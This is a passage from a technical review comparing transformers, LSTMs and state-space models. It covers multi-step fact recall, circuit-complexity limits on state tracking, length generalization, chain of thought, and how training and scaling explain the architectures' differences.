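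A standard transformer can therefore represent the solution and learn it through training. This weakens Wang and colleagues' claim that the problem comes from the transformer's non-recurrent design. The design makes a second copy necessary, but the data determine whether the network learns that copy. The fix relies on each part of a question always appearing in the same position, so it may not work on ordinary sentences.

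Evidence from pretrained models suggests a similar but less clear division between layers. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) intervened on attention heads in GPT-2 Large in 100 cases. Heads that mainly affected the bridge entity tended to be in earlier layers than those that mainly affected the final answer, but many heads affected both.

They also tested the effects of editing facts in a trained model. After edits to GPT-2 XL with ROME, a standard method, the model recalled 61.5% of the new facts directly, but correctly answered only 12.5% of the two- to four-step questions that depended on them. When Zhao and colleagues instead edited the components that were active in multi-step questions, these figures rose to 73.9% and 49.0%. Better recall explains some of the improvement on multi-step questions, but probably not most of it.

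### Using the same layers twice

Another way to make a fact available in the upper layers is to give them the same weights as the lower ones. Wang and colleagues made layers 5 to 8 copies of layers 1 to 4, so a fact learned in the lower half was also in the upper half. The network began to answer questions about isolated facts, though much later than questions about practiced ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested the same arrangement on all four types of question. They call it a loop because the output of the four layers goes through them a second time. The table compares it with the standard network and also includes a looped network based on the newer Llama design.

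| First fact | Second fact | Standard GPT-2 design | Looped GPT-2 design (%) | Looped Llama design (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practiced | Practiced | Perfect | 100 | 100 |
| Isolated | Practiced | Improves late | 97 | 99 |
| Practiced | Isolated | Near chance | 97 | 83 |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near chance | 84 | 54 |

On real facts written in English, the two looped designs scored 79% and 74% when only the second fact was isolated, and 66% and 62% when both were.

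This comparison is unusually clean. Both versions of the GPT-2 design apply eight layers, but the looped one has only half as many separate layer weights, so extra capacity can't explain why it does better. (Sharing layers also helped the transformers of Csordás and colleagues recombine operations on strings.)

Shared weights help only if the second pass can use what the first one produced. The activation for Michelle at the end of the first pass has to resemble the one the network would form if the word "Michelle" were its input. Zhang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the bridge entity's activation in layer 5 and its activation as an ordinary input in layer 1. The similarity was about 0 in the standard network and 0.81 in the looped one.

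Pretrained transformers can also benefit from a second pass. Venuto and Venuto describe a 2024 study in which Biran and colleagues copied an activation from a later layer back into an earlier one. The models then correctly answered up to 66% of the two-step questions they had failed. The missing fact was evidently in the model, and the lower layers could use it once they had the bridge entity.

Sharing weights doesn't solve the whole problem. The networks of He and colleagues also shared weights, but they needed much more training or more data before they could use newly learned facts as the second fact in a question. Sharing lets a network use a stored fact at either stage, but the network must still learn to represent the entity in a compatible form at both.

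### The limits of a single layer

These experiments show what networks learn. There are also mathematical limits on combining facts, though they apply to a different situation, in which the prompt supplies the facts. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, consider a prompt that lists n people's mothers and n people's professions, then asks for the profession of John's mother. In mathematical terms the answer is f(g(x)), where x is John, g gives a person's mother and f gives a person's profession. They prove that a single attention layer can't answer all such questions correctly if

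H (d + 1) p < n log₂ n

Here H is the number of attention heads, d is the length of each head's output and p is the number of bits per number.

The proof follows from how attention sums information. At the position that must give the answer, each head receives a weighted sum from the sentences about professions, consisting of d numbers, plus one number for the total weight. The layer computes these sums before it has identified John's mother, so they would have to contain everyone's profession. A list of n arbitrary values takes n log₂ n bits.

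For a layer with 12 heads, 64 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the left side of the inequality is 12,480 bits, so the limit applies once there are more than about 1,220 people. For 2,000 people, the theorem implies an error rate of at least 14% on random lists.

The bound assumes one layer and random functions, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it breaks down for several layers. They also point out that g hardly matters to the proof, so the same argument applies to a single lookup, such as where Einstein was born, if the answer must appear at a position that doesn't contain his name. A second layer can use the first layer's output, as in the induction circuit. The theorem therefore can't explain the failures of Wang and colleagues' eight-layer network, which stored its facts in its weights and combined the practiced ones almost perfectly.

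*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends this type of argument to deeper networks by using longer chains of functions. The resulting limit depends on the number of steps in a chain relative to the number of layers, and two steps are few for a modern model.

Writing out the intermediate result removes the difficulty for a single composition. Once the model has written the name of John's mother, finding her profession is an ordinary lookup. For facts stored in the weights, writing has the same effect as a loop, because the word "Michelle" then enters the network at the first layer and the lower layers can look up Michelle's birth year even if the upper layers never stored it.

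For longer chains, Peng and colleagues prove that the number of written steps a single layer needs grows at least in proportion to √(n / Hdp). With the constants in their proof and the layer above, this requires more than one step only when the function has over 100 million entries. The result says something about how the cost grows, but not about prompts of realistic length. (Longer serial computations belong with state tracking.)

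Recurrent models have limits of the same kind. *Limits of Deep Learning* (Zubić, Soldá and colleagues, 2024) proves that a one-layer SSM with a state of d numbers must make errors on f(g(x)) if (d² + d)p is less than n log₂ n. The proof relies on the SSM's linear update. The way the state changes while the model reads f depends only on the tokens for f, so what the model keeps from those tokens can't depend on g(x).

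An LSTM's state-dependent gates avoid this restriction. If the prompt gives x, then g, then f, an LSTM could in principle store John's name, replace it with his mother's when it reads the sentence naming her, and later replace hers with her profession. It would need to remember only one name at a time. If f came before g, the LSTM would have to store all of f, and the counting bound would apply again.

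Transformers have a proven advantage on long chains of lookups in the prompt. According to *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024), a transformer of constant width can follow a chain of k links with a number of layers that grows as log k. A recurrent network needs either k layers or a width that grows at least as N/k⁶, where N is the input length. But for two links, this width requirement doesn't apply to a recurrent network with two layers. For eight links, k⁶ is 262,144, so the required minimum width is small unless the input is very long.

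### Would an LSTM fail in the same way?

I know of no experiment that trains an LSTM on Wang and colleagues' task, although one may exist. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) includes intervention tests on 90 two-step items in three generations of Mamba, but Mamba is a state-space model (SSM), not an LSTM. The layer mismatch is therefore a good explanation of transformers' own errors, supported by causal evidence and a successful repair, but it doesn't explain well why earlier architectures did worse. If anything, it suggests that recurrent networks should have had an advantage.

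Suppose a one-layer LSTM has learned both facts and now reads "Barack", "wife", "born". After "wife", its state should contain Michelle, since that is the answer it learned to give at this point. At "born", it applies the same function to this state that it applied to "Michelle born" in training:

h = f(state containing Michelle, "born")

If the state after "Barack wife" is similar enough to the state after "Michelle", the LSTM will retrieve 1964 without a second copy of the fact. But training might not make the two states similar. The standard transformer didn't align its activations this way, and Lake and Baroni's recurrent network represented "jump" quite differently from other verbs.

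In the closest available comparison, *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested pretrained transformers and linear recurrent models on facts given in the prompt. The questions required following a link from one person to another and then giving the second person's birth year. Signs of success first appeared in a model with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. Transformers did little better than the recurrent models, whose state could easily hold the few sentences involved. Hybrids of the two were also unreliable. At this scale, neither access to every earlier token nor recurrence from one token to the next was enough for reliable two-step reasoning.

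## Tracking a changing state and handling longer inputs

Recurrent networks do better than transformers on some tasks. An LSTM trained on strings of up to 40 bits can tell whether a string of 500 bits contains an odd number of 1s, while a transformer with the same training barely beats guessing. A good explanation of transformers' successes has to predict these failures too. Most involve state tracking or length generalization, which means staying correct on inputs longer than those in training.

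### Parity and swaps by hand

The odd-or-even task is called parity. A recurrent network needs only one bit of state, which flips at every 1:

| Input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State (1 = odd so far) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rule is the same at every step, so a network that has learned it can apply it to a string of any length.

A transformer with 12 layers has 12 rounds of computation, whether the input has 6 bits or 6,000. It can still compute parity, because the order of the bits doesn't matter. One attention layer can count the 1s by weighting all positions equally, and the feedforward block after it can work out whether the count is odd.

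Counting doesn't work when order matters. If five objects are in the order ABCDE, swapping the first and third, then the third and fifth, gives CBEDA. The same swaps in the opposite order give EBADC. A recurrent network can store the current order and update it after each swap. A transformer can combine the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, then keep combining the results in pairs. Eight swaps take three rounds and 1,000 take ten, so the number of layers this method needs grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

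### What a fixed number of layers rules out

We can use circuit complexity, which classifies problems by the size and depth of the circuits that solve them, to study whether a cleverer method could work with a fixed number of layers. TC⁰ contains the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve if their size grows at most polynomially with the input's length and their gates can check whether at least k of their inputs are 1. NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length, but uses simpler gates. Most researchers believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. Tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹, so if TC⁰ contained this problem, it would contain all of NC¹.

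William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal had earlier shown that a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the number of bits it uses for each value is proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. Unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, such a transformer can't track five objects through arbitrarily many swaps in a single pass. The result also covers transformers that use ordinary 16-bit numbers, but it doesn't give the input length at which a particular transformer will fail.

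*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* proves the same limit for S4 and Mamba. In an SSM, the effect of an early token on the current state depends on the product of all the matrices A_t since then. Mamba's matrices are diagonal, so each number in the state is multiplied by its own factor at each step, and a constant-depth circuit can multiply all the factors together at once. S4 uses the same matrix at every step, so the circuit only has to compute a power of that matrix. Working step by step therefore doesn't let either model compute anything that a constant-depth circuit can't.

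LSTMs and Elman networks apply a nonlinear function at every step, so the argument doesn't cover them. The paper also proves that one recurrent layer with a nonlinear update can simulate any finite-state machine (a device with a finite set of states and a fixed rule for moving between them), so it can solve the five-object problem.

The paper's experiments used three sets of 60 operations each: the even rearrangements of five objects, a second set whose problem is in TC⁰, and addition modulo 60. Order matters in the first two, but the hard limit applies only to the first. A one-layer recurrent network learned all three at every length tested. On the first two, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as sequences grew, and the transformer needed at least as many as the two SSMs. The complexity result can't explain this for the second set. Either these architectures can solve only some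 problems in TC⁰, or constant-depth solutions exist and training doesn't find them.

It's also unclear how often ordinary text contains the hard version of state tracking. The paper's examples are people trading coins, variables exchanging values in a program, and chess moves written as a starting square and a target square. But the difficulty depends on the format. An established test in which a model follows objects through a story belongs to the hardest class only when its usual wording is changed.

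### Linear updates that can swap

A model can track state while keeping the linear update, and with it most of the speed of parallel training. The simplest example is tracking parity with a single number as the state. If each 1 multiplies the state by −1 and each 0 leaves it unchanged, the sign shows whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Mamba multiplies its state by factors between 0 and 1, which can shrink a number but never change its sign.

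For larger states, the corresponding condition is on the matrix's eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks the state in particular directions. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) notes that restricting eigenvalues to between 0 and 1 limits state tracking, while a range from −1 to 1 lets a model compute parity and compose rearrangements. According to *DeltaProduct* (2025), DeltaNet, a linear recurrent design, needs only a factor of 2 to make this change, and one layer can then track any sequence of two-object swaps. Both papers credit the result to Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues.

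Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, give a small example. DeltaNet's matrix, in simplified form, is I − βkkᵀ, where I leaves the state unchanged and k is a key of length 1. With k = (1, −1)/√2, the two ends of the range are

β = 1: (2, 3) → (2.5, 2.5)
β = 2: (2, 3) → (3, 2)

The first averages the two numbers, which erases their order. The second swaps them. Standard DeltaNet keeps β below 1, and doubling its range makes the swap possible.

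The researchers trained three small models to report the value of one of five variables after a short program had repeatedly swapped their values. One model was a transformer, and the other two were linear recurrent networks that differed only in the range of their eigenvalues. The transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the number of swaps rose. The recurrent network with the wider range stayed nearly perfect at every length tested, up to 128 swaps. The one with the narrower range scored 22% at 128 swaps, where guessing would score 20%.

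On a recall task, the ranking reversed. Each program listed up to 128 bits, and the model had to give the bit at a given position. The transformer remained almost perfect, while the recurrent network's accuracy dropped to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. A hybrid of the two did well on both tasks, and only the hybrid stayed accurate when the program first swapped a set of positions and then looked up the bit at one of them. Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid can solve this combined problem at any length, with the recurrent layers tracking the positions and attention retrieving the bit. A transformer alone can't (again assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ), nor can a recurrent network alone once the list is too long for its state to hold.

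They then built a 7-billion-parameter hybrid that closely matched Olmo 3, an open transformer, except that it replaced the three quarters of layers that attended only to recent tokens. If state tracking mattered much in ordinary training, we would expect the largest gain on code, but the hybrid scored lower on code after pretraining (17.1 against 19.6) and only slightly higher after a second stage of training (32.9 against 32.1). It gained more clearly on long inputs, scoring 76.9 at 64,000 tokens on RULER, a test of long-context abilities, against 70.9 for the transformer when both used the same method of extending the context. At 4,000 tokens, the transformer scored higher (95.8 against 92.8).

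*M²RNN* (2026) proposes a recurrent language model that has a nonlinear update, like an LSTM, but uses a matrix as its state.

### Formal languages, 2022

The best-known comparison on tasks of this kind is *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022). The Chomsky hierarchy ranks formal languages by the memory needed to process them. Regular languages need only a fixed number of states, and higher levels need a stack or a tape. The researchers trained networks on inputs of up to 40 symbols and tested them on inputs of 41 to 500 symbols. Each score is the best from ten random seeds and, for transformers, also from five position encodings.

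| Task | Elman network (%) | LSTM (%) | Transformer (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100.0 | 100.0 | 52.0 | 50 |
| Arithmetic modulo 5, no brackets | 100.0 | 100.0 | 24.2 | 20 |
| Position after moves around a circle | 100.0 | 100.0 | 61.9 | 20 |
| Reverse a string | 62.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 | 50 |
| Duplicate a string | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 50 |
| Add two binary numbers | 50.3 | 55.5 | 54.3 | 50 |
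| Sort symbols | 27.9 | 99.3 | 91.9 | 20 |

The first three tasks are regular, and both recurrent networks solved them. When the researchers plotted an Elman network's states on parity, they found four clusters, one for each combination of the result so far and the most recent bit. The network had learned the rule worked out by hand, but it also stored the most recent bit, which it didn't need.

All three networks failed to reverse, duplicate or add long strings, which fits the difficulty LSTMs have with copying. Recurrent networks with an added tape solved all three tasks, so success here depended on the form of the memory. The transformer did best on tasks where order matters least, such as sorting a few kinds of symbol, which requires only counting each kind.

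The transformer's failures are limited evidence because it had to give its whole answer at once, without writing out intermediate steps. Parity is also in TC⁰, so fixed depth can't explain the transformer's 52% on that task. Delétang and colleagues suggest that the cause was how the transformer handles position. Its first-layer activations on strings of 50 symbols resembled those on strings of 40, but those on strings of 150 were completely different, so later layers received input unlike anything in training.

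### Right at trained lengths and wrong beyond them

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) call a solution a shortcut if it reproduces the steps of a finite-state machine using far fewer layers than there are steps. Counting for parity and combining swaps in pairs are both shortcuts. They prove that every finite-state machine has a shortcut of logarithmic depth, and that a large class of machines has shortcuts of constant depth.

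Transformers can learn them. The researchers trained GPT-2-like networks with up to 16 layers on 19 machines, using random sequences of 100 steps. The best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on every machine, including the five-object one, but training was unstable and some runs got worse as they went on. In a task about a walker moving left and right along a line with walls at both ends, some attention heads found the most recent time the walker had reached a wall, as the theory had suggested.

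A shortcut can be exact in principle and still fail on new inputs. To compute parity by counting, the feedforward block must classify each possible count as odd or even, and it learns to do this only for counts it has seen. Fewer than one in a thousand random strings of 100 bits contain more than 65 ones. When Liu and colleagues tested trained transformers on strings with unusual proportions of ones, without changing their length, accuracy fell for counts that were rare in training. An LSTM remained perfectly accurate because its state after 80 ones is the same as after two.

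The transformers also failed on longer strings. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training, so that the network saw every position used in the test, helped but didn't solve the problem. Since the positions were then familiar, the remaining failures support the explanation by counts. LSTMs also did better when training revealed the correct state at only a few steps. They learned the five-object task at every level of sparseness tested, while transformers often didn't.

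Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked for such shortcuts inside language models. They trained Pythia and GPT-2 models, some pretrained on text and some not, to give the order of three or five objects after each of 100 rearrangements. To trace the computation, they changed the first rearrangement, then restored the original activations for the first t positions at one layer and checked whether the original answer came back. The number of positions they had to restore grew roughly exponentially with the depth of the layer. Combining rearrangements in pairs would produce this growth, because each layer would double the number of steps that a position summarizes. They found no sign of step-by-step updating.

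Some of the networks used a variant in which they first worked out whether the total rearrangement took an odd or even number of swaps, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then combined rearrangements to find the correct order among the rest. The order of the training examples alone could determine which method a network learned. The networks without the odd-even step generally stayed correct on longer sequences than those with it, but all of the networks were accurate up to about the trained length and then failed abruptly.

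The complexity result doesn't explain that drop. Pythia-160M, the main model in the study, has 12 layers. If each layer doubles the number of steps combined, seven layers are enough for 100 steps and 12 would be enough for 4,096. The theorem describes a real limit, but the network fails long before reaching it, as recurrent networks do with recall.

### Predicting which tasks extend

Shortcuts sometimes keep working on longer inputs, and researchers have proposed two theories to predict when. Both build on RASP, a small programming language that Gail Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021, in which each instruction corresponds to something a transformer's layers can do. In 2023 Hattie Zhou and colleagues proposed a restricted version, RASP-L, which leaves out instructions that would be hard for a transformer to learn, such as most arithmetic on position numbers. They conjectured that a transformer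 tends to generalize to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length.

Copying a string with no repeated tokens should therefore work. The program finds its latest output token in the input and outputs the one after it, as an induction head does. If tokens repeat, this rule is ambiguous and no comparably short program is known, so copying should fail. The researchers' experiments agreed with both predictions. The theory leaves some room for judgment, because they chose the list of instructions and "short" has no exact cutoff.

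C-RASP, which Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024, is stricter. Its programs can count the positions that meet a condition and compare the counts. Because it is a formal logic, one can prove that a task has no program. Xinting Huang and colleagues then used a version of it to predict length generalization. A C-RASP program can decide whether a string has more 1s than 0s by comparing two counts, but it can't compute parity, which requires the remainder after division by 2. In experiments, transformers handled longer strings on the first task and failed on parity. The 2022 results of 91.9% for sorting and 52.0% for parity also fit.

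The distinction between TC⁰ and NC¹ doesn't explain why parity is hard in practice even though a one-layer solution exists. Both theories do, but neither predicts how an LSTM will behave.

### Finding by position and finding by content

Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, traced a similar contrast to single attention heads. A positional head attends to a place regardless of what is there, while a symbolic head attends to a symbol wherever it is. They compared two tasks with the same structure. In the number task, the last token gives the number of places to step back, the token there gives the next step, and so on until the network reaches a letter. In the letter task, each token is a pair such as GD, whose second letter points to the earlier pair that begins with D.

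A 12-layer transformer with one head per layer, trained on each task, reached high accuracy only once its heads had become clearly positional or clearly symbolic. The number task needed both kinds of head, while the letter task needed only symbolic ones. On the number task, the network learned one-step problems first, then two-, three- and four-step problems as more positional heads appeared.

The researchers then worked out how well each kind of head can single out its target as the input grows. The models used rotary position encoding, which represents a position by rotating the query and key vectors through an angle. Picking out one of n positions is then like picking out one of n points on a circle, and the more points there are, the closer the nearest neighbor is. In their simplest construction, the gap between the highest matching score and the second highest is at most

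positional: 2π² / n²
symbolic: 1 − cos(2π/a − nθ)

where a is the number of letters and θ is the rotation per position. With 8 letters and θ = 0.0027, a value taken from their trained model, the limits for an input of 100 tokens are about 0.002 and 0.13. A small gap means that the softmax spreads its weight over the wrong tokens. These limits apply to a head with a single rotation speed, while real heads combine many, so the formulas predict a pattern and not exact lengths.

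The pattern held when Urrutia and colleagues lengthened the inputs with extra tokens that the network could ignore. Accuracy on the letter task stayed above 90% up to 850 tokens, 53 times the trained length, but the network barely generalized on the number task. They also gave one-step versions of both tasks to GPT 5.4, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, with written reasoning switched off. At 100 tokens, every model scored below 10% on the number task and above 65% on the letter task.

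This finding connects the transformer's strengths and weaknesses more closely than the complexity results do. Matching by content underlies recall and induction, where transformers did better than recurrent networks, and it extends well to longer inputs, while counting places does not. Urrutia and colleagues didn't train a recurrent network on either task, so the finding explains when transformers fail but doesn't show how LSTMs would compare.

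### Writing out the steps

All these limits apply to a transformer that answers in a single pass. If it writes intermediate results first, which researchers call chain of thought, each new token gets a further pass through the whole network and can build on what is already written, so the number of steps in sequence can grow with the length of the text. For parity, the model can write the running result after every bit:

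| Bit read | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result written | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The model needs only the previous result (0) and the current bit (1) to write the last 1. It doesn't have to count, so unfamiliar counts aren't a problem.

Liu and colleagues trained transformers this way, with attention adjusted to favor recent tokens. On parity and bracket matching, these networks, like the LSTMs, remained perfect on strings longer than those in training. They differed from the ordinary transformers in that they could read their previous state and their attention favored recent tokens. More detailed answers in the training data don't explain the improvement, because the ordinary transformers had also learned from the correct state at every position. The experiment is close to a transplant test in reverse, since it gives a transformer a form of recurrence and the missing ability appears.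 It doesn't separate the effect of the written states from that of the bias toward recent tokens.

Writing out steps takes time, because the model has to produce them one after another, and it can still make mistakes. In parity, one wrong intermediate result reverses every later one. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers by the school method takes 10,000 products of single digits, and a model that gets each one right 99.99% of the time, with independent errors, would get them all right only 37% of the time. It also has to find the right pair of digits for each product. Finding them by position relies on the kind of attention that extends poorly to longer inputs. Writing place labels next to the digits would let the model search by content instead.

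Delétang and colleagues also tested multiplication and search, with every network answering without written work. On binary multiplication, no network got above 59%, even with an added tape. The number of steps grows with the square of the input's length, but these networks could take only one step per token. The search task was to find the unknown number in an equation, which means evaluating the equation for each possible value. The best score was the LSTM's 68%. Written steps would let a model try the values one at a time. But 20 unknowns that can each be 0 or 1 have over a million combinations, and taking more steps doesn't help a model choose which combinations to try first. An LSTM that searched would face the same number of combinations, so this difficulty doesn't distinguish LSTMs from transformers.

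## Training, data and scale as rival explanations

An LSTM can fail at a task that its design allows it to do. LSTMs were slow to train, their training signal faded over long distances, and their training data often lacked the kinds of combinations that appeared in the test. These explanations lead to different predictions. Slow training matters only where more data would have helped, a fading signal should do the most harm over long distances, and gaps in the data should hurt transformers too.

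### Slow steps and fading signals

Graphics processors, the chips that train most neural networks, are fast at large matrix multiplications and poor at long chains of small steps. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *When recalling in-context, Transformers are not SSMs*, name this as one of two problems that severely limited recurrent networks. An LSTM must update its state one token at a time, while a 12-layer transformer needs only 12 rounds for a text of any length, because the whole text is available during training. Training on many texts at once keeps the chip busier but does not shorten the LSTM's chain of steps. Researchers could therefore train an LSTM on less text with the same hardware and training time.

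The other problem is that the error signal fades. A network learns to store a word from an error signal sent back from the later position where the word mattered. In a recurrent network, this signal travels back through every step in between, and each step multiplies it by some factor. A factor of 0.9 leaves 0.003% of the signal after 100 steps, while a factor of 1.1 makes it almost 14,000 times larger. In an LSTM's memory cell, the factor is the forget gate's value, so the signal fades at the same rate as the memory. With a common choice of starting weights, the gate begins at about 0.73, which leaves 0.004% of the signal after 32 steps. Training can raise the gate's value, but it has to use this weakened signal to do so.

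Attention connects two positions directly, so the number of steps a signal takes between them depends on the number of layers and hardly at all on the distance. Attention can therefore still be part of an explanation based on training, by making long-range connections easier to learn.

Slow training explains little of the failures on SCAN or the small recall tasks, where the networks could go through all the available data many times. But it may explain why researchers never pretrained an LSTM in the way that seems to have helped T5 with the held-out verb.

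### Early and late tokens

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They also trained LSTMs on the same data with the same 1,024-token context. They measured loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the correct next token. With the same number of parameters, the LSTMs did as well as the transformers on tokens near the beginning of the context but worse on later ones.

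The transformers' loss kept falling at later token positions, and it fell faster in larger models. Later tokens are easier to predict only if a model uses the extra context, so the LSTMs evidently used distant text less. Olsson and colleagues later measured in-context learning the same way, by comparing the loss on an early token with the loss on a late one.

Both architectures were trained on the same text, so access to data can't explain this difference. But the pattern fits several other explanations: a state that loses old information, the lack of a mechanism for matching tokens, or a training signal that fades before it reaches the relevant word. Kaplan and colleagues also found that a transformer learns short-range patterns first and long-range ones later in training. If LSTMs learn in the same order but more slowly, they will look weakest on late tokens whenever training stops too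 early.

### A gap that grows with compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much more compute an LSTM needs to predict text as well as a transformer. Their LSTMs had one layer and 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters, and their transformers had 1.6 to 29 million. All of them trained on web text in sequences of 128 tokens, and the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture. They subtracted 1.9 from every loss, their estimate of what no model can avoid, and fitted a curve to the rest:

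LSTM: remaining loss = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)
transformer: remaining loss = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The exponents matter most because they make the compute gap widen with every improvement in loss. To reduce its remaining loss by 10%, a transformer needs about 3.1 times as much compute, while an LSTM needs about 4.8 times as much. At a remaining loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute, and at 2.5 it needed 29 times. At 2017 compute levels, the estimated gap is about 77 times.

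Later refinements to the transformer don't explain this. A version with an older activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093. But the comparison with LSTMs doesn't isolate attention, because the largest transformers had 16 layers with feedforward blocks between them, while the LSTMs had a single layer. Gundlach and colleagues chose one layer because two-layer LSTMs did worse at every size they tried, possibly because deeper LSTMs are harder to train.

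Other training details also put the LSTM at a disadvantage. To save computation, the researchers followed a 2017 recipe and cut off the LSTM's error signal after 32 tokens. It therefore never received a direct signal to remember anything for longer than that, whereas the transformer could learn from connections across all 128 tokens. The same recipe recommended dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to prevent memorization. In a test on a small LSTM, removing dropout lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9. According to the fitted curve for LSTMs, that improvement would otherwise take roughly eight times the compute, about as much as the whole gap between the architectures at the easier target. This comparison is rough because the small LSTM lies slightly outside the range of the fit. The researchers left dropout off in their main experiments, but they acknowledge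 that other settings could narrow the gap or even change the trend, since they found very little research on scaling LSTMs.

The figure of 77 is also uncertain because it comes from extending the curves to more compute than the experiments used. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much such extrapolations depend on the exponents by changing the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction. Their estimate of the total gain in efficiency by 2023, which includes other improvements, then ranged from 485 to 35,860, with a central value of 3,360.

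These were also very weak language models. A remaining loss of 2.5 means a total loss of 4.4, at which a model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1.2%. The experiments provide no evidence about whether the networks could recombine words or learn a task from examples.

### A recurrent design that scales well

A newer recurrent design reverses the ranking. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a descendant of the LSTM, in 672 training runs. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters and trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformers at every level of compute tested.

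The xLSTM results don't show that the LSTM of the 1990s could have competed with transformers, because xLSTM changes the design. It uses a cell that can be trained in parallel, whereas the old LSTM had to compute each state from the previous one. It also alternates recurrent layers with feedforward blocks, much as a transformer does with attention layers. The main difference between xLSTM and a transformer is therefore how they combine information from different positions. If a recurrent layer does well in that setting, some of the one-layer LSTM's disadvantage probably came from the rest of its design or from its training.

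xLSTM's advantage comes mostly from needing less compute than a transformer of the same size. When Beck and colleagues chose the best model size for each compute budget, xLSTMs and transformers fell close to a single line relating loss to size, so xLSTM wasn't noticeably better at a given size. But it could be larger for the same compute budget, because its recurrent layers need less compute than attention over the 8,192 tokens in each training sequence. Gundlach and colleagues used 128-token sequences, where attention needs little compute and a recurrent network saves much less.

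Three of the five authors, including Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, work at NXAI, which publishes the xLSTM code. Both architectures used a training recipe adapted from one for xLSTM, which could have favored xLSTM. But the best transformer size grew with compute at the rate an independent study had found, so the transformers were probably not badly trained.

The study measured only loss, not recall or performance on long-context tasks. Suppose one token in 50 requires looking something up, and on those tokens one model assigns the correct answer only 37% as much probability as another does. Its average loss would be only 0.02 higher. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that loss varies by about that much between runs of the same model with different random seeds. A model could therefore be much worse at retrieval without a visible disadvantage in loss. This was true of the Mamba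 models that failed on the phonebook.

### Learning rates and recall

Experiments on recall show directly that poor training can look like a lack of ability. Okpekpe and Orvieto trained small networks on a version of associative recall with about 8,000 symbols and several queries per prompt. They varied the learning rate, which determines how much each training step changes the weights. Attention did well over a wide range of rates, while Mamba and Hyena scored near zero at most rates but almost perfectly at a few.

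In their influential 2023 benchmark, Simran Arora and colleagues tried only a few widely spaced learning rates, so they could have missed these narrow windows. With a finer search, Mamba solved the task on inputs much longer than its width. Earlier studies had concluded that recurrent models could do this kind of recall only if they were about as wide as the input was long, so at least part of that apparent memory limit was a failure to find good training settings. Even with better settings, Hyena still did much worse than attention in narrow networks.

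The architectures also needed different kinds of scaling. One-layer recurrent networks improved as they became wider, while a one-layer transformer failed at any width. The transformer succeeded when Okpekpe and Orvieto added a short convolution to the keys or the values, but not when they added one only to the queries. This is expected from the induction mechanism. Attention will therefore look better in a comparison of narrow two-layer networks, and recurrence will look better if the networks have one wide layer.

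Okpekpe and Orvieto also found that Mamba could solve the task without its convolution, though it had failed without one in the experiments of Arora, Rathi and colleagues. The two results may be compatible, because Okpekpe and Orvieto tested networks up to eight times as wide and counted a design as successful if it reached 95% at any tested combination of width and input length. Still, their result weakens the argument that LSTMs should be bad at recall because they lack a convolution.

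The most informative comparison was with DeltaNet, which has a fixed-size state like Mamba's but was the only recurrent design tested that trained as reliably as a transformer. Okpekpe and Orvieto suggest that this is because the two models update their states differently. Mamba multiplies old information by a decay factor at every step, which also shrinks the training signal, while DeltaNet's update can leave most of the state intact. If they are right, the narrow windows come from this decay and not from the fixed size of the state. But DeltaNet also stores more in its state, and the test covered only one-layer networks with widths up to 256.

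They didn't train an LSTM. But Lee and colleagues did, and their LSTMs did well at recall in only a few runs, which suggests that only a narrow range of settings works well.

### Which combinations the training data covers

For recombination, the data may matter more than the architecture. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, tested plain feedforward networks, which have neither attention nor recurrence. Each task in their main experiment combined a few modules from a larger set, where a module is a matrix of numbers Θ_k. The correct output for an input x was

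y = Ω ReLU(Σ z_k Θ_k x)

The numbers z_k specify which modules the task uses and how strongly. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and Ω is a matrix that all tasks share. If each task uses three of 16 modules, there are 560 possible selections, and many more tasks once the strengths vary. The network received x and a description of the task, and was tested on combinations that had not appeared in training.

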